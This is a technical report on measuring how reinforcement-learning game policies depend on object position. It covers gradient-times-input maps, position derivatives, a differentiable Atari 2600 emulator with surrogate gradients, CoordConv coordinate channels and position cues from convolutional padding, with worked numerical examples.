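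Describe the object by a smooth brightness profile b(u), where u is the distance from its centre, and put the centre at position p. On a black background, pixel i has brightness xᵢ = b(i − p). When p grows slightly, the object slides right, and each pixel takes on the brightness that was just to its left. The brightness of pixel i therefore changes at a rate of minus the picture's spatial slope there, meaning how quickly brightness rises from left to right. The chain rule gives

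df/dp = −Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (spatial slope at pixel i)

In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues used the same construction to train networks to recognise handwritten digits. They called the rate of change of the picture its tangent vector and multiplied it by the network's derivatives. They added a training penalty that pushed the result towards a chosen value, normally zero, since a 3 is still a 3 when it shifts slightly. A game-playing policy usually needs to respond to changes in position, because it must move the paddle according to where the ball is.

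Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, derived the formula for deformed pictures, where each pixel has its own displacement. Their version has no minus sign because their displacement is the offset from each pixel to the point where its new brightness is read, so a displacement to the right moves the picture left.

For example, we can replace the one-pixel sprite with a soft one of brightness (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). We estimate the spatial slope at each column as half the difference in brightness between its right and left neighbours, treating anything beyond the screen as black. That gives (0.25, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.25). Each column's term in the sum is minus its weight times its spatial slope, as listed in the table.

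| Policy | Terms for columns 1 to 5 | Position derivative | Total of gradient-times-input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0, −0.5, 0, 1.5, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Flat | −0.5, −1, 0, 1, 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Falling | −1, −1.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Centred | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The totals in the last column still don't distinguish the rising, flat and falling policies. The position derivative does, and it gives the rising and centred policies the same value, as it should, because a move affects them equally. (With a soft sprite, the individual gradient-times-input scores do carry a trace of position. The rising policy's are 0.5, 2 and 1.5 across the sprite, and the falling policy's are 1.5, 2 and 0.5.)

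The centre column contributes nothing because brightness is level there. The terms are large only where brightness changes across the picture, so a map of them is bright at an object's edges and dark in a uniform interior. Alaifari and colleagues noted that their deformations were also concentrated at edges. For a bright object on a dark background, the spatial slope is positive at the left edge and negative at the right, so the two terms have opposite signs wherever the gradient has the same sign at both edges. Physically, moving the object to the right darkens the pixels at its left edge and brightens those at its right.

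The signs are essential in these pairs. The flat policy ignores position, and its terms cancel exactly. Taking absolute values before adding the terms, as many programs do for gradient maps, would give the flat policy a total of 3, the same as the rising and falling policies and more than the centred policy's 2. The flat policy would then appear at least as sensitive to movement as the others, even though it doesn't respond to movement at all.

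### Interpolation, and how far the derivative reaches

Another way to get a gradual change is to keep the sharp sprite and interpolate. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, needed this for a network layer that crops or rotates its own input. Copying the nearest pixel gives no useful derivative, since a small shift normally copies the same pixel again. Bilinear sampling instead mixes the neighbouring pixels in proportion to how close they are. A one-pixel sprite that has moved a fraction t of the way from column 3 to column 4 then has brightness 1 − t in the old column and t in the new one. The output is

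(1 − t) · w₃ + t · w₄

whose slope is w₄ − w₃. Sliding left gives a slope of w₃ − w₂ instead, with position still counted rightwards. When the two slopes differ, there is no single derivative at column 3, and a program has to use one side or an average. For the weights (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), the slopes are −1 and +1 and average to zero, even though a full step either way drops the output from 1 to 0. A position derivative of zero is therefore not proof that position doesn't matter.

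*Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) criticises bilinear sampling for being extremely local, because in two dimensions each sample uses only the four closest pixels. A derivative through such a sampler can't include information from pixels further away.

Blurring the picture somewhat extends the range of shifts over which a slope-based approximation works. In *An Iterative Image Registration Technique with an Application to Stereo Vision* (1981), Lucas and Kanade matched two pictures of one scene by approximating a shifted picture as the original plus the shift times its slope. The approximation works for small shifts and is less accurate where the brightness curve bends sharply. For a sine-wave pattern, their method, which recomputes the estimate after each correction, finds the right shift only if the initial error is less than half a wavelength. Blurring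 removes the shortest waves, so the method can start from a larger error. But blurring over an area much larger than the object can erase it, so a ball three pixels wide can be blurred only a little.

A jump longer than the object's own width is a harder case. The derivative uses the network's slopes only at the edges of the object's present location, and after such a jump the object covers none of the same pixels. Nonlinearity adds a further problem. Take the rising policy and add a hidden unit,

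h = ReLU(−2x₁ − x₂ + x₄ + 2x₅ − 1)

which lowers the output by 4h. With a one-pixel white sprite, h is zero in columns 1 to 4 and 1 in column 5, as if the policy had learned to avoid the right-hand edge. The outputs for the five columns are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0.

When the sprite is in column 3, h is off and contributes nothing to the gradient, which is still (0, 1, 2, 3, 4). The gradient correctly predicts a change of +1 for a move of one column. For a move of two columns it predicts +2, but the output falls by 2, so even the complete raw gradient gets the sign wrong. The actual change can be measured by drawing the sprite in its new place, restoring the background where it used to be, and running the network again. On an 84-by-84 observation, drawing the sprite in every column at a fixed height takes at most 84 forward passes and gives the whole curve of output against horizontal position.

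Alaifari and colleagues searched for small deformations of photographs that would make two image classifiers give a wrong label. They succeeded on about 99% of the photographs that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly, and the largest displacement in a picture averaged about 0.6 of a pixel. The search took about four steps on average, and they recomputed the derivatives at each step because the old ones no longer fitted the deformed picture. These deformations move different parts of the picture in different directions, so the experiments don't show that sliding a whole object by half a pixel would have the same effect.

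Some of the response to a tiny shift comes from the pixel grid rather than the game. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) measured how the outputs of hundreds of image classifiers change under an infinitesimal shift of the whole picture. They wrote the shift into the program and computed the derivative by automatic differentiation. They traced much of the sensitivity to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid appears as false coarse detail. Nonlinear activations and layers that shrink the picture both cause aliasing. They describe their measure as only a proxy for the response to large shifts.

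The 2013 DQN's preprocessing shrinks 160 columns to 84, so a sprite that moves one pixel on the console moves about half a pixel in the network's input. Neighbouring cells in the network's second layer are eight input pixels apart, so shifting a ball on a plain background by eight input pixels, away from the borders, moves that layer's response by exactly one cell. A shift of one input pixel changes how the ball lines up with the filters, so the response can change shape. A derivative at one location therefore mixes this alignment effect with whatever the policy has learned about where the ball is.

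### Motion across stacked frames

A stack of frames records the object's position in each frame, and the differences between these positions encode its velocity. For example, a white one-pixel sprite might be in column 2 of the earlier frame and column 3 of the current one, where each frame has five columns. If the current frame has weights (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and the earlier frame has the same weights with their signs reversed, the output is the current column minus the earlier column, which is the velocity, here 1.

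The map gives the current sprite a score of 0 and the earlier sprite a score of 1, so all the credit falls where the sprite used to be. Adding 2 to every current weight and subtracting 2 from every earlier weight doesn't change how the policy plays, because the two changes cancel as long as each frame has one white sprite. But the scores become 2 for the current sprite and −1 for the earlier one. Other constants would give other pairs of scores, all summing to 1. Velocity depends on the two positions jointly, and the policy's behaviour doesn't determine how to divide the credit between the frames.

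The position derivatives are the same for both versions. Moving the sprite one column right in only the current frame raises the output by 1, and moving it the same way in only the earlier frame lowers the output by 1. Moving it in both frames leaves the output unchanged, because this policy responds to the sprite's speed and not its position.

For a longer stack, write the object's position in each frame as p + vt, where p is its current position and v its velocity in pixels per frame. Time t is 0 for the current frame and −1, −2 and −3 for the earlier ones. If dₜ is the position derivative for the object in frame t alone, then

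df/dp = Σ dₜ

df/dv = Σ t · dₜ

In the two-frame example, d₀ is 1 and d₋₁ is −1, so the derivative for place is 0 and the derivative for velocity is 1. To test the effect of place, an auditor has to move the object by the same amount in every frame. If the auditor moves a ball ten columns in only the latest frame, the ball seems to have jumped ten columns, and the policy may react to the jump.

Brightness also affects how a policy measures motion. When an object slides by a small amount between frames, the brightness of each pixel changes by roughly minus the velocity times the spatial slope of the brightness. Lucas and Kanade recovered the shift by dividing the brightness difference by the slope, so the estimate is the same for a dim object and a bright one. A linear policy can't divide by the slope, so if the sprite dims to 0.5 in both frames, the two-frame policy's output falls from 1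 to 0.5, exactly as if the sprite were moving half as fast.

### Position on the screen and position in the level

So far, an object's position has meant its place on the screen. In a scrolling game, a camera moves along the level, and the screen shows only part of the level at a time. If the camera's left edge is K pixels into the level, an object at level position L appears at screen position L − K.

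If the camera follows the player exactly and the player runs ten pixels to the right, L and K both grow by ten. The player's sprite stays on the same pixels, and everything fixed in the level slides ten pixels to the left. To first order, the effect of each pixel of progress on the output is therefore minus the sum of the scenery's position derivatives, and the player's sprite contributes nothing. With a fixed camera, only the player's sprite contributes. The derivative with respect to the player's screen position therefore measures the effect of progress through the level only when the camera is fixed.

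The Sonic the Hedgehog benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) separates position on the screen from position in the level. The agent receives a screen image 320 pixels wide and 224 tall. Its distance reward is proportional to how far right it has moved from its starting point, reaching 9,000 at the end of the level, and it also gets a bonus for completing the level. Halfway along, 4,500 of the distance reward remains. A good value function should therefore depend on level position, but the observation doesn't give that position as a number. A network without memory has to infer it from the scenery, and if two stretches of a level look identical, it must give them the same value.

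A game-playing network might learn that a certain palm tree appears only near the end of a level. A gradient-times-input map of its value output could then highlight the tree, correctly indicating that fading the tree would change the value estimate. The tree's position on the screen could matter very little, yet the network would be using the tree to estimate where the player is in the level. Only moving the tree to an early part of the level would reveal this.

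The same distinction applies to the coin against the right-hand wall. The wall is at a fixed place in the level, but with a moving camera the coin can appear anywhere on the screen. An auditor who wants to know how the agent would act further along the level needs the game to draw the new frame. Shifting the current frame isn't enough, because it doesn't contain the scenery that would scroll in at the edge.

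## A game console made differentiable: gradients reach content but not position

To calculate a policy's position derivative, an auditor must know how the picture changes as an object moves. For five pixels, we could write that down by hand. In a real game, the console draws the picture, so the derivative has to pass back through the console to the number in memory that holds the ball's column. Ordinary emulators, the programs that imitate a console, can't provide this derivative because they work in whole numbers and yes-or-no decisions.

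In June 2026, Maier and colleagues released a preprint describing an Atari 2600 emulator that supplies derivatives from the screen back to the registers, the memory and the joystick. They built one version in Julia and one in JAX, both of which can differentiate programs automatically. Coding agents wrote large parts of both versions.

Maier and colleagues chose a console because its workings are completely known. With a deep network, nobody has an independent account of what determines its output, so a plausible attribution map can't be checked against one. The idea comes from Jonas and Kording, who in 2017 applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a MOS 6502 processor. Those methods produced structure that looked meaningful but did not recover how the chip is organised. The Atari 2600 runs on a cheaper version of the same chip. Jonas and Kording could not test gradient methods, because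 their processor was not differentiable.

### Memory reads and stored choices

A program reads memory by going to an address and fetching the number stored there. Suppose addresses 0, 1 and 2 hold the numbers 7, 40 and 12, and the program reads address 1. Maier and colleagues write the address as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1, and multiply it by the memory:

0 · 7 + 1 · 40 + 0 · 12 = 40

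The sum gives the same result as before, but it has a slope with respect to each cell's value, which is 1 for the cell that holds 40 and 0 for the other two. If the 40 is a sprite's colour, a gradient can now run from a pixel on the screen back to the byte that stores the colour. The address still has no slope, because it only determines where the 1 goes.

The console makes many other choices. When two objects overlap, a priority rule decides which one appears at each pixel. The processor selects the operation for each instruction it reads. The emulator records each choice during the forward pass, and the backward pass sends the gradient only to the value that was chosen. Max-pooling layers in neural networks work the same way. Given 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, such a layer outputs the largest number, 0.9, and its slope is 1 for the 0.9 and 0 for the others.

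Suppose a sprite with colour value 40 passes in front of a wall with colour value 12. The pixel takes the sprite's value, 40, so its gradient is 1 with respect to the sprite's colour and 0 with respect to the wall's. The zero is correct because a slight change to the wall's colour would not change the pixel. But it doesn't show how the pixel would change if the sprite were gone or the wall were in front.

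A sprite's shape is a row of bits, with a 1 wherever the sprite's colour should show. One way to make a pixel differentiable with respect to its bit g is to write the pixel as g · 40 + (1 − g) · 12, where 40 is the sprite's colour value and 12 is the background's. The slope is then 28. On the console, g is always 0 or 1, but the formula is linear in g, so 28 is also the full change in the pixel when the bit flips from 0 to 1.

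According to Maier and colleagues, storing the choices makes the whole content path differentiable without approximation. That path includes register values, sprite colours, graphics bits and the step that combines overlapping objects by priority.

### Exact frames and substitute slopes

Some steps need more than a stored choice. A conditional branch is an instruction that jumps to another part of the program if a one-bit flag has the right value. Suppose the next instruction is at address 100 without the jump and at 110 with it. Nothing lies between the two, so the address has no useful slope with respect to the flag. Maier and colleagues therefore define a smooth gate:

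g = 1 / (1 + e^(−αz))

next address = 100 + 10g

Here z is +1 when the flag calls for the jump and −1 when it doesn't. The sharpness α sets how abruptly the gate opens. With α = 6 and z = 1, g is 0.9975 and the next address is 109.975, which no program can use. A device called the straight-through estimator corrects this by adding the difference between the hard and soft values:

result = soft value + (hard value − soft value)

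The sum is exactly 110, so the program continues normally. During backpropagation, the emulator treats the bracket as a constant, so the gradient is the slope of the soft value, here 0.148 per unit of z. This is a surrogate gradient, a chosen substitute for the derivative of a step that has no useful derivative.

Every step returns its ordinary value in the forward pass, so the differentiable mode produces the same frames as the ordinary mode at any sharpness. Maier and colleagues prove this step by step for a run of any length. They also compared both of their emulators with Xitari, the emulator that DeepMind released with DQN. After a standard start-up, the working memory matched byte for byte over 30 frames and the screen matched pixel for pixel over 60 frames, about one second of play, on all 64 games. One game drew differently on every run of Xitari because Xitari filled some of the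 cartridge's memory from the clock. Matching it required a fixed seed in both emulators.

These checks establish that the frames are correct, but they don't test the gradients, because sharpness values of 2 and 20 produce identical frames with very different gradients.

### Why the column gets no gradient

The console copies a sprite's colour from a byte in memory to a colour register and then to the pixels, and each copy passes a gradient back. But the console sets the sprite's column by the timing of a write to the video chip. The column then determines which pixels receive the colour, just as an address determines which cell a program reads.

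The column changes in whole steps, so no pixel has a nonzero slope with respect to it. A stored choice doesn't change this, because it passes the gradient only to the colour that the console placed in column 3. Max-pooling similarly passes the gradient to the largest number but not to that number's location.

In the emulator, gradients therefore reach values but not indices, and this distinction only roughly matches the one between what something looks like and where it is. A game might animate a figure by reading its shape from a different part of the cartridge for each pose. The gradient would then reach the bits of the current pose but not the address that selected it, so an auditor could get a zero for a change of shape for the same reason as for a change of column.

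Maier and colleagues restore the missing slope with the bilinear sampler from the previous section. At a whole column, the sampler draws the ordinary sharp sprite, so the frame is unchanged. But the pixels now have a slope with respect to the sprite's position. For a move to the right, the slope is negative at the column the sprite is leaving and positive at the column it is entering.

### The Space Invaders test

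Maier and colleagues tried this on the original Space Invaders program, in a scene 35 seconds after start-up. The joystick moves a cannon left and right along the bottom of the screen. They computed the derivative of the whole screen with respect to the joystick's "right" input, first without a sampler and then with one on the cannon's position. They also computed which joystick input would move the cannon to the right.

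| Method | Share of the screen gradient on the cannon | Right | Left | Up and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | none, zero at every pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the sampler | 100% | +35.7 | −35.7 | 0 |

Read as a saliency map, the naive gradient would wrongly imply that the joystick has no effect on the screen. With the sampler, the map was bright along the cannon's edges, where a position derivative should be. The signs and zeros in the reverse test are also correct. The magnitude of 35.7 is less informative, because the console's wiring determines which way the cannon moves but not the size of a surrogate slope.

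I think the zero is the more informative result, because it comes from real game code and shows that a gradient can vanish for an input that plainly matters. The 100% is weaker evidence, since the researchers knew where the gradient stopped and put the sampler there. A sampler on the cannon's position can spread the gradient only over pixels that the cannon covers or is about to cover. The test confirms that the chain from joystick to screen is connected and has the right signs in one scene of one game, but not that the method would find a connection nobody knew about. Maier and colleagues call it a proof of concept, not an evaluation of explanation methods.

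### How the choice of sharpness changes the gradient

In a separate study, the same kind of gate as in the branch set a single sprite's position by blending a left and a right position. The slope of the sprite's position with respect to z was therefore α · g · (1 − g) times the distance between the two. Maier and colleagues measured the strongest gradient on the screen at z = 0.25 for three values of α. The table gives the gate values and slopes calculated from the formula, and their ratios reproduce the measured peaks in the last column.

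| Sharpness α | Gate g | α · g · (1 − g) | Peak relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.470 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.818 | 0.895 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.133 | 0.15 |

A sharper gate is steeper in the middle, but its steep part is narrower. At α = 2 the gate rises too gently to have a large slope anywhere. At α = 20 it has almost finished opening by z = 0.25, so its slope there is small. As α increases further, the gate approaches the console's real yes-or-no step and the gradient shrinks to zero everywhere except at the switch, so a substitute too close to the real console loses the gradient it was meant to provide.

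The best value of about 6 applies at z = 0.25, but a real flag on the console has z at +1 or −1. There the same formula gives slopes of 0.210 for α = 2, 0.0148 for α = 6 and about 0.00000004 for α = 20, so a sharpness of 2 gives a slope 14 times as large as a sharpness of 6. This makes it risky to compare the gradients of two game variables. If one variable affects the screen through two branches and the other through none, the first variable's gradient is multiplied by this small factor twice, and the variable may look unimportant only because of how the program is written.

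Maier and colleagues use a softmax with a temperature to choose among many columns. Raising the temperature spreads the sprite's possible positions from about 1.3 pixels to about 6, so the gradient reaches more distant columns. Blurring the picture has a similar benefit, but with the softmax, the blur can be limited to the backward pass so that the frame stays sharp.

They also tested a version without the straight-through estimator. The soft values run the game in this version, so each one must round to the correct whole number. A soft memory read averages neighbouring cells, which gives the result a gradient with respect to the address. Jumps on this processor cover at most 127 addresses, and a byte holds at most 255. From these limits they derived a safe setting of α = 6 and a temperature of 0.14 for memory reads. They recommend it because it gives the strongest gradient that still keeps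 the game exact.

Slightly outside the recommended setting, at α = 5.5 and a temperature of 0.145, Space Invaders remained recognisable but lost a column of invaders because the program misread a sprite's position. In another run, at a temperature of 0.1444, the first error came only after 2,365 frames, about 40 seconds of play, so a short test can miss such errors. The recommended setting guarantees only that the game plays correctly, not that the slopes are a good guide to the effects of larger changes.

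### From a policy's pixels to a game variable

No agent plays in any of these tests. Maier and colleagues state that their gradients explain the known machine, not a policy, and that they have not ranked any attribution methods. They say the emulator makes it possible to explain a policy and to rank methods, but as of early October 2026 nobody appears to have published a follow-up that does either. How gradient-times-input would perform on this console is therefore an open question.

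The calculation itself is a straightforward use of the chain rule. Let v be a game variable, such as the byte that holds the ball's column, and let f be an output of the policy. Then

df/dv = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂v)

where the sum runs over the pixels xᵢ. Backpropagation through the policy gives the first factor, and backpropagation through the console gives the second. In practice, a program would continue the same backward pass from the network into the emulator.

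The four small policies from the previous section show what this adds. The sprite is white (brightness 1) and is in column 3. The gradient passes from the screen directly to the brightness, and through the sampler to the column.

| Policy | Weights | Slope for brightness | Slope for column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Flat | (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Falling | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
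| Centred | (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The slopes for brightness equal the scores on the original pixel maps, which could not distinguish the first three policies. The slopes for the column match the change in each output when the sprite moves one step to the right.

The emulator stores its screen as palette indices, which are entry numbers in a colour table, but DQN receives brightnesses. Converting indices to brightnesses takes a table lookup, and an index has no gradient for the same reason that an address has none. The program also has to look up the colours before it applies the sampler, because the sampler blends neighbouring values. Blending brightnesses correctly makes a sprite halfway between two pixels light each by half, whereas blending indices would turn the midpoint between colour 10 and colour 90 into colour 50, which could be any colour.

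With a frame stack, the program must also sum the position derivatives over all four frames, as in the previous section, to score position separately from motion.

Computing time should not be the main obstacle. With many copies of the game running at once on an older consumer graphics card, the JAX version executed about 2.95 million processor instructions a second without gradients and 2.80 million with them. But a single frame takes a few tens of thousands of processor cycles, and these figures don't include running a policy.

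The combined slope is the product of the policy's gradient and the console's. If any part of the console's gradient is a surrogate, the combined slope is a surrogate too, even if the policy's gradient is exact.

### Multiplying by a column number or a palette index

A gradient-times-input score for a game variable would be the combined slope multiplied by the variable's value. For a pixel's brightness, zero means black, so the product estimates how much the pixel changes the policy's output compared with a black pixel. Zero has no such natural meaning for a column number.

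The white sprite is still in the middle of the five columns. The table shows the rising policy's score for the column under four ways of numbering the same screen.

| Numbering | Number of the sprite's column | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1, left to right | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| From 0, left to right | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| From the middle, left to right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From 1, right to left | 3 | −1 | −3 |

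The picture and the policy are the same in every row. The slopes also agree, since all four mean that a step to the right raises the output by 1. Only the scores differ, because each compares the sprite's position with whichever position is numbered zero. To get a meaningful score, an auditor has to pick a reference column c₀ and multiply the slope by c − c₀. The result estimates how much the output differs because the sprite is in column c instead of c₀. This estimate is exact for this policy, but for a deep network it may hold only over short distances.

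Even with a sensible zero, the scores for brightness and column may not add up to the output. With columns numbered from 0, the rising policy's output is s · c, the brightness times the column. In the middle column, s is 1 and c is 2, so the output is 2. The slope is 2 for brightness and 1 for the column, so each variable scores 2 and the total is 4, twice the output. Each variable gets full credit for an output that the two produce jointly, as a product. The scaling rule from earlier explains the factor of two. Multiplying both variables by k multiplies the output by k², and differentiating f(kx) = k² · f(x) as before gives scores that sum to 2f(x).

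Palette indices are worse, because the numbers are only labels. Suppose entries 5, 6 and 7 have brightnesses of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.2, and a sprite uses entry 6. Estimating the slope from the two neighbours gives half of 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.05 per step. This suggests that changing the index hardly matters, although a step in either direction would darken the sprite by at least 0.7. Gradient-times-input then multiplies the slope by 6, which is an arbitrary index. If someone moved white from entry 6 to entry 100 and updated the game to match, every frame would look the same but the score would be different.

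For variables like these, it is more useful to ask what the policy would do at another specific value. According to Sarpong and Commey, gradient scores can be used to answer such causal questions only under assumptions about how the data arise, and users rarely state those assumptions. On a console, the process that produces the frames is fully specified, so the auditor can make the change directly. The auditor writes a new column into memory, lets the game draw the frame and runs the policy on it. *OCAtari* (2023), one of the object-centred environment sets mentioned earlier, also lets users edit the console's memory to create new situations. The auditor should still check the resulting frame, because a game may store an object's position in several places or overwrite the edited byte before drawing.

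Editing is slow when nobody knows which variable matters. At any moment, there are 32,640 possible single-byte changes to the console's 128 bytes, but one backward pass gives a slope for every byte. An auditor could use those slopes to decide which bytes to edit first. But a byte that acts only as an index gets a slope of zero, as the joystick did in Space Invaders, unless someone has already put a substitute in its path, so a zero slope is not a reason to skip a byte.

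## Policies that receive position as an input of its own

The Atari console uses a sprite's column to choose which pixels to draw, and the gradient can't pass through that choice. A designer can avoid this by giving the network position as numbers, which have gradients and gradient-times-input scores just as pixels do. These scores are easy to compute, but they depend heavily on conventions that don't affect how the policy plays.

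### What a coordinate channel adds

*An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution* (Liu, Lehman and colleagues, 2018) introduced a layer called CoordConv, which adds two channels to an image before an ordinary convolution. One channel holds each pixel's row number and the other its column number, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. In an image five columns wide, every row of the column channel is (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1). The channels are the same in every frame, and training changes the weights applied to them but not the channels themselves.

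The filters apply weights to the coordinate channels just as they do to any other channel. In the 2013 DQN, the 16 first-layer filters have 4,096 weights on the four stacked frames, and two coordinate channels would add 2,048. If training sets the added weights to zero, the layer is an ordinary convolution.

A small network shows how a filter can use a coordinate. Take a screen with one row and five columns, all black except for one white sprite. At each pixel, with brightness x and column coordinate u, the network computes

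h = ReLU(4x + u − 2)

and its output is

f = 2 · (sum of h over all pixels) − 4

On a black pixel the sum inside the rectifier is negative, so h is 0. On the white pixel h is 2 + u, and the output is 2(2 + u) − 4 = 2u. The filter has the same weights at every position and the final sum weights all columns equally, so the output depends on the sprite's column only through the coordinate channel.

Liu and colleagues proposed the CoordConv layer because ordinary convolutional networks were surprisingly bad at converting between pixels and coordinates. In one test, a network received a picture with a single white pixel and had to output the pixel's coordinates. A network with convolutional and fully connected layers was off by less than half a pixel on average when the test locations were scattered among the training locations, but it failed completely when they filled a quadrant missing from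 training. A CoordConv network handled both cases with 900 parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the other network.

### The Atari results of 2018

Liu and colleagues also added the layer to A2C, a method that trains a policy and a value function together, and compared final scores, averaged over ten runs, on nine Atari games. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the layer had no effect.

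| Game | Convolution | CoordConv | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,462.5 | 2,005 | 0.0821 |
| Amidar | 1,092.75 | 1,137.5 | 0.2265 |
| Asterix | 16,250 | 35,300 | 0.0003 |
| Asteroids | 2,082.5 | 1,912.5 | 0.1124 |
| Bank Heist | 932.5 | 1,330 | 0.1736 |
| Centipede | 3,359.5 | 3,424.5 | 0.8703 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,557.5 | 3,945 | 0.0065 |
| Robotank | 2.75 | 3.5 | 0.2899 |
| Seaquest | 1,780 | 1,780 | 0.4057 |

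The paper counts six games as improved, two as similar and one as slightly worse. In a blog post of the same title, Liu, Molino and Such (2018) explain that an improvement could mean faster training or a better final score. On final scores alone, only Asterix and Ms. Pacman have p-values below 0.05. A strict correction for testing nine games lowers the threshold to 0.0056, and Ms. Pacman's p-value is slightly above that. The layer made no immediate difference to Ape-X, which learns action values as DQN does. Liu, Molino and Such suggest that coordinates may help explicit policies more than they help action values.

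The evidence that coordinate channels help an Atari agent is good for one game and suggestive for a few others. It covers only scores, and an agent could learn faster with the channels without using them to choose its action on a given frame.

### Dividing the scores between picture and coordinates

When the small network's sprite is in column 4, u is 0.5. The output has slope 2 · 4 = 8 with respect to the white pixel's brightness, so the brightness scores 8. The slope with respect to the coordinate at that pixel is 2, so the coordinate scores 2 · 0.5 = 1. The units at the black pixels are off, so all other inputs score 0. Adding the biases' contribution of −8 to these scores gives the output, 8 + 1 − 8 = 1.

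If the sprite moves, the picture score stays at 8 and the coordinate score equals 2u. The split separates content from position cleanly here, but how it divides the total depends on the weights. With the filter changed to ReLU(6x + u − 3) and the final constant to −6, the output is still 2u for a white sprite in any column, but the picture score is 12. The coordinate's share of the total, ignoring signs and biases, falls from 1/9 to 1/13, although the two networks play identically as long as every sprite is white.

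The coordinate's slope is more useful than its score. The slope measures how the output changes when a pixel's coordinate changes and the picture stays fixed. In a network that treats all columns alike, relabelling every pixel as one column further right has the same effect as moving the whole picture one column right, apart from border effects. The slopes over the coordinate channel therefore add up to the derivative of the output with respect to the picture's position. In the example, they add up to 2 per unit of u. Neighbouring columns are 0.5 apart, so this is 1 per column, which matches the rise in output when the sprite moves one column.

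A dense layer breaks this equivalence. Suppose the small network also has direct weights of (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) from the five pixels to the output. For a white sprite, these weights add −2u, which cancels the 2u from the coordinate route, so the output is 0 in every column. The coordinate channel still has a slope of 2 and a score of 2u, so someone reading the map would wrongly conclude that the policy's output depends on the sprite's position.

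Part of a coordinate channel's score may not depend on the frame. If a network gives a direct weight of 3 to the coordinate entry in the last column, where u is 1, that entry adds 3 to the output and scores 3 on every frame, so it acts as a bias. Comparing maps from several frames reveals this, because the score never changes.

### Where the axis starts

As with the console's column numbers, a coordinate's score depends on which point on its axis is zero. Suppose a policy receives an object's coordinate as a single number u, measured from the centre, and outputs 2u. When the object is in the centre, the score is 0.

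Now rescale the coordinate to run from 0 to 1, so that u′ = (u + 1)/2. The same policy is 4u′ − 2. On the same frame u′ is 0.5, the slope is 4 and the score is 2. The output is still 0, because the −2 is now a bias that the scores leave out. Stretching the axis would have made no difference by itself, since halving every value doubles the slope. Moving the zero from the centre to the left edge is what changed the score. (Adding a constant to all pixel values causes the same trouble for brightness.)

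CoordConv scales coordinates from −1 to 1, and an agent described later in this section scales them from 0 to 1. The table applies both conventions to the first small network, with its weights adjusted so that the outputs stay the same. The percentages are the coordinate's share of the sum of absolute scores.

| Sprite's column | Output | Picture score | Coordinate score, axis −1 to 1 | Coordinate score, axis 0 to 1 |
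|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 8 | −2 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| 2 | −1 | 8 | −1 (11%) | 1 (11%) |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 (0%) | 2 (20%) |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 (11%) | 3 (27%) |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 (20%) | 4 (33%) |

Position seems irrelevant when the sprite is in the middle with one axis, and when it is at the left edge with the other. The difference in coordinate score between two frames is the same with both axes. For example, the score rises by 2 when the sprite moves from column 2 to column 4.

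When a single object's coordinate is set to zero, the object is at least somewhere it could be, but a coordinate channel full of zeros describes no game state, because it labels the ball, the paddle and both walls as being in the middle column at once. The channel never changes during play, so the policy has never received one full of zeros, and its output for that input is little evidence of how it plays.

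### Position through dense layers and borders

A score of zero on the coordinate channels doesn't show that the policy ignores position either. The object may be at the axis's zero, as above, or the network may give the channels no weight because it gets position elsewhere, for example from a dense layer, as DQN does. Impoola averages over the grid before the dense layer, which removes that source of position, but convolutional layers can still derive position from the borders of the picture.

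On the five-column screen, for example, a filter can copy each pixel one column to the left. A layer with such a filter usually pads the picture with zeros so that the output keeps its width. A sprite in column 3 moves to column 2, but a sprite in column 1 disappears. If a network stacks four of these layers and adds up the lit pixels in all four outputs, the total is one less than the number of the sprite's starting column. A sprite that starts in column 1 is gone after the first layer and gives 0, while one that starts in column 5 is still there after the fourth and gives 4.

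This output exactly matches that of the "rising" policy from earlier in the report, and the network computes it without coordinate channels, a dense layer or column-specific weights. Its gradient-times-input score also falls entirely on the white pixel. If the network had coordinate channels and ignored them, they would score 0.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that trained convolutional networks can detect where something is in a picture. A single layer with one 5-by-5 filter, zero padding and a global maximum learned to classify patches perfectly by whether they were in the top left or the bottom right. Kayhan and van Gemert also tested larger networks on photographs shrunk to 56 by 56 pixels and placed in one of two corners of a black canvas, which they surrounded with increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier,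 could still distinguish the corners with a border of 128 pixels, whereas no pixel in an 84-by-84 game frame is more than 42 pixels from an edge. BagNet-33, whose units each cover only 33 by 33 pixels, failed far from the border, so the distance at which a network can detect position depends on how much of the picture each unit covers.

Those networks were trained to predict location. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found position information in networks that were not. Islam, Jia and Bruce froze two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and trained one small convolutional layer on top to output the same left-to-right ramp for every photograph. The table gives the rank correlation between the output ramp and the true one, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

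| Features the small layer received | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The photograph itself | 0.012 |
| VGG16 | 0.742 |
| VGG16 with its padding removed | 0.381 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.933 |

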